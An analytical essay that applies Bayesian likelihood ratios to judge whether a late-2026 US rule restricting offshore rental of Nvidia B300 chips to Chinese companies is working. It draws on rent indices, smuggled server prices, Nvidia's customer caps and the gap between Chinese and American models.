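The rent of a B300 fell 7% on Liquid Compute's index, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on November 24. B300 rents in China reportedly rose by nearly 10%. If both changes cover the same weeks, rents in China rose by about 18% relative to rents elsewhere (1.10 ÷ 0.93).

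Either change alone has many possible explanations. Rents outside China could fall because new data centers opened or demand for AI slowed. Rents inside China could rise because a popular new model attracted more users. But most of these causes would move both rents in the same direction, since companies in and outside China use the same chips for similar work. A new barrier between the two markets lowers rents abroad and raises them in China, because it leaves data centers abroad with spare chips and Chinese customers with too few.

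An analyst can put this in numbers, again invented for illustration:

| What the analyst sees | Probability if the rule bites | Probability if it does not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents fall outside China | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.0 |
| Rents rise inside China | 0.70 | 0.45 | 1.6 |
| Both | 0.45 | 0.06 | 7.5 |

Multiplying the first two ratios gives only 3.1. The ratio for both together is much higher because, if the rule is not a real barrier, a fall outside China makes a rise inside China less likely. Seeing both would raise the probability that the rule is a real barrier from 50% to 88%.

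That figure is too high for this case, partly because the rent data are weak evidence. The index comes from a company that wants to become an exchange for computing power, and Stan does not say that the index covers Asia in particular. The November rent for a B300 was still 58% above the $4.55 charged a year earlier, and a 7% dip after such a climb could be an ordinary correction. The comparison also begins at the end of October, more than two weeks before BIS announced the rule.

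### A server price from before the rule

The most dramatic number in the November coverage was the price of a smuggled B300 server in China, which Downing put at $2.8 million. That figure dates from a week before the rule, but a reader who saw it later in the month could easily think the rule had caused the rise.

The price predates even Downing's article. On November 3, *媒体：英伟达要求数据中心客户减少对华业务* (Sputnik, 2026) summarized a Financial Times report that a set of B300 chips cost about $600,000 abroad and $2.8 million in China in October. Traders were therefore asking about 4.7 times the foreign price weeks before BIS announced anything.

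An analyst can credit the rule with raising prices only by showing that they rose faster after November 16 than before. They seem to have risen more slowly. Between April and October, the price went from about $1 million to $2.8 million, an average increase of almost 19% a month. Reports from late November and early December put it at $3 million to $3.4 million, only 7% to 21% above the October price. Buyers may have been waiting to see how strictly the US government would enforce the rule, or sellers may have expected resold B300s to reach China. The slowdown is weak evidence too, since these are asking prices from different reporters. The fairest likelihood ratio for the server price is about 1.

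### Nvidia's own limits on cloud customers

Nvidia had begun restricting offshore rental before the government did. *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) describes how the company told cloud providers to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. Nvidia's sales staff gave the instruction orally, and it applied only to new contracts. The Financial Times cited five people, and Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied their account.

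According to Sputnik, a Singapore company told the newspaper that cloud providers would struggle to comply because there were not enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States. Even without the BIS rule, a data center in that position would look for American customers, offer lower rents and perhaps resell chips it had ordered for Chinese clients. The cap therefore raises the probability of diverging rents when the rule is ineffective. If the analyst raises that probability from 0.06 to 0.2, the likelihood ratio falls from 7.5 to 2.25, and a 50% belief rises only to 69%.

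Daily rents would help separate the two causes. If most of the 7% fall came between November 3 and 15, the cap is the more likely cause, and if it came after November 16, the rule is. Stan reports rents only for the end of October and November 24, so we can't tell when between those dates they fell.

Later events are harder to explain by the cap alone. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a November 26 CNBC report that chip sellers were refusing to supply neoclouds, companies that rent out AI computing power, if any of it would go to Chinese customers. This is stricter than both Nvidia's 49% cap and the rule, which allows up to 12 million units without a license. But it makes sense as a reaction to the rule. A seller's liability depends on what it knows about the customer's business, so refusing everyone with Chinese clients is the safest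 policy. If most sellers do the same, the rule will have a larger effect than its text requires, at least until sellers learn how BIS enforces it.

Nvidia also had another reason to be careful that month, because Megaspeed was under investigation. Nvidia might have halted some shipments to the region without a new rule, but a halt covering four of the five countries that BIS had just named was probably a response to the rule.

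Nvidia may have introduced the cap because it expected the US government to act. If so, the cap's effects count as effects of American policy as a whole, even though the rule did not cause them. An official judging whether pressure on offshore rental is working should count the effects of both the cap and the rule, while one deciding whether to keep this particular rule should count only what the rule added.

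### Several reports from one source

Sputnik reported the $2.8 million price on November 3, followed by *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) on November 7 and Downing's article on November 9. All three report it alongside Nvidia's new limit on Chinese business, the subject of the original Financial Times story, so they almost certainly took the price from there. Only the Financial Times had asked anybody about the price, though a reader may think three outlets have confirmed it.

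Counting repeated reports as independent evidence quickly inflates confidence. Suppose one report of a high price has a likelihood ratio of 3.5. An analyst who treats three such reports as independent multiplies their ratios and gets about 43, which raises a 50% belief to 98%. If the second and third reports only repeat the first, the combined ratio is still 3.5 and the belief should be 78%.

To avoid this, an analyst can trace each claim to the journalist who first reported it, then to that journalist's sources. Reports that trace back to the same sources count once. By this test, the shipment halt looks better supported than the server price. AIAIAI.FYI upgraded the story to "confirmed" after The New York Times reported it independently of the Financial Times. The site also listed two trade publications, but at least one was repeating another outlet's report. The analyst should therefore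 count two original reports.

Two journalists working independently may still have called the same dealer, because the market for resold B300s is small and people who run marketplaces are easy to reach and welcome publicity. Duhamel and Jain both profit if more owners sell or rent out spare chips, and stories about a sudden surplus may persuade some to do so. CNBC's unnamed sources could be their customers or competitors. It is therefore best to treat the resale offers and the spare capacity as one body of evidence, which the bank loans and the shipment halt support from outside the trade.

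Evidence that doesn't come from dealers is valuable for the same reason. In *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* (Liu), the Israeli security firm Lava said it had found 32 B300s through monitoring systems linked to the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company. That is only four servers, and Lava found them before the rule, so the discovery can't help judge the rule. But a similar count every few months could show whether more B300s were running in China.

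### Models and total computing power as a check

All of this evidence concerns access to chips, but if the controls are meant to hold back Chinese AI, the analyst should also look at the models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public American models on December 3. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a gap about twice as large in cybersecurity.

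Neither figure measures the effect of the November rule. Epoch AI published its figure before the rule, and a model available on December 3 had almost certainly finished most of its training before November 19. The two figures are a baseline for later comparison. They also show that four years of earlier controls had not left Chinese developers far behind on general tests, though copying from American models may partly explain this.

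The gap also has causes other than chips. Raschka put the best American model with downloadable weights, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the leaders, and no export rule limits how many chips Amazon may buy. The measured gap also depends on release dates. If a Chinese model matches the best American model of three months earlier, and no Chinese company releases anything better for the next two months, the gap grows from three months to five, even if a much stronger Chinese model is almost finished. Comparing the gap just after each major Chinese release avoids most of this problem.

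Epoch AI's median figures imply that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, not counting chips rented abroad. If Chinese companies were renting another 500,000 and the rule took away half of those, they would lose about 10% of the computing power available to them. If they were renting 2 million and the rule took away half, they would lose 26%. Because the amount rented is so uncertain, this range is only a rough guide to the possible loss. No estimate of China's total computing power yet covers the weeks since the rule.

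The companies most affected could lose a larger share of their computing power than the country as a whole, because large internet companies rented much of the computing power and used it for training. Tencent's warning about a future version of Hunyuan and its plan to move money from Nvidia to Chinese chips both fit such a loss. But both concern future losses, not computing power Tencent had already lost.

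### A judgment and what would change it

The table combines the evidence for the claim that the rule has already raised costs or caused delays for large Chinese companies. The careless column counts repeated reports as independent evidence and omits Nvidia's cap. In the careful column, the rents have a ratio of 1.5 instead of the 2.25 calculated earlier, because they partly repeat the evidence from the resale offers.

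| Evidence | Careless ratio | Careful ratio |
|---|---|---|
| China's warning of countermeasures | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Server price of $2.8 million, in three reports | 43 | 1 |
| Resale offers, halted shipments and loans | 3 | 3 |
| Rents falling outside China and rising inside | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Combined | About 1,060 | About 5 |
| Belief, starting from 50% | 99.9% | 83% |

The ratios are judgments, and another analyst could reasonably arrive at anything from about 70% to 90%. The rule is probably already making rented computing power harder or more expensive to get. It is less likely, perhaps 55%, that by June 2027 the rule will have cut Chinese companies' total computing power by at least 5%, because operators could still get licenses, customers could move to small data centers, and smugglers could bring in some of the resold chips. A visible slowdown in Chinese models by June is even less likely,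 perhaps 20%, because companies can protect their most important training runs and let their customers bear the shortage.

Several observations over the next six months should change these estimates:

| Observation | When | More likely to be working if | Less likely to be working if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licenses for data centers with Chinese customers | From February 17 | BIS refuses most of them | BIS approves most of them |
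| Nvidia's shipments to Southeast Asia | By January | They stay suspended, or resume only for buyers without Chinese customers | They resume on the old terms |
| B300 rents in and outside China | Monthly | They continue to move apart | The gap returns to its October level |
| Resold B300s | By March | Buyers outside China install them | They turn up in Shenzhen |
| Spending at Tencent and Alibaba | Results in March and May | They spend less, or get fewer chips for their money | They rent as much as they had planned |
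| Gap between Chinese and American models | After each major Chinese release | It grows over two or more releases | It stays near three months |

Some of these signs need checking before they count as evidence. Washington might loosen the rule in trade talks, since the truce with Beijing expires on January 10, or revise it after public comments close on January 19. Either change would end the test early without showing that the original rule had failed. A stable gap between models would also mean little before the summer, when more of the new models will have been trained under the rule.

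BIS's licensing decisions would be the most informative. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that BIS would approve most applications if the rule is restricting Chinese companies, and a 40% chance if it is not. If BIS approved most applications in February, her belief that the rule is working would then fall from 83% to 55%. If BIS publishes no figures, she could check whether Malaysian data centers still have Chinese customers in March. Malaysia has told 117 approved data center projects to comply with the rule, according to the Financial Times report that Stan summarized, so some of their operators will have to say publicly whom they serve.
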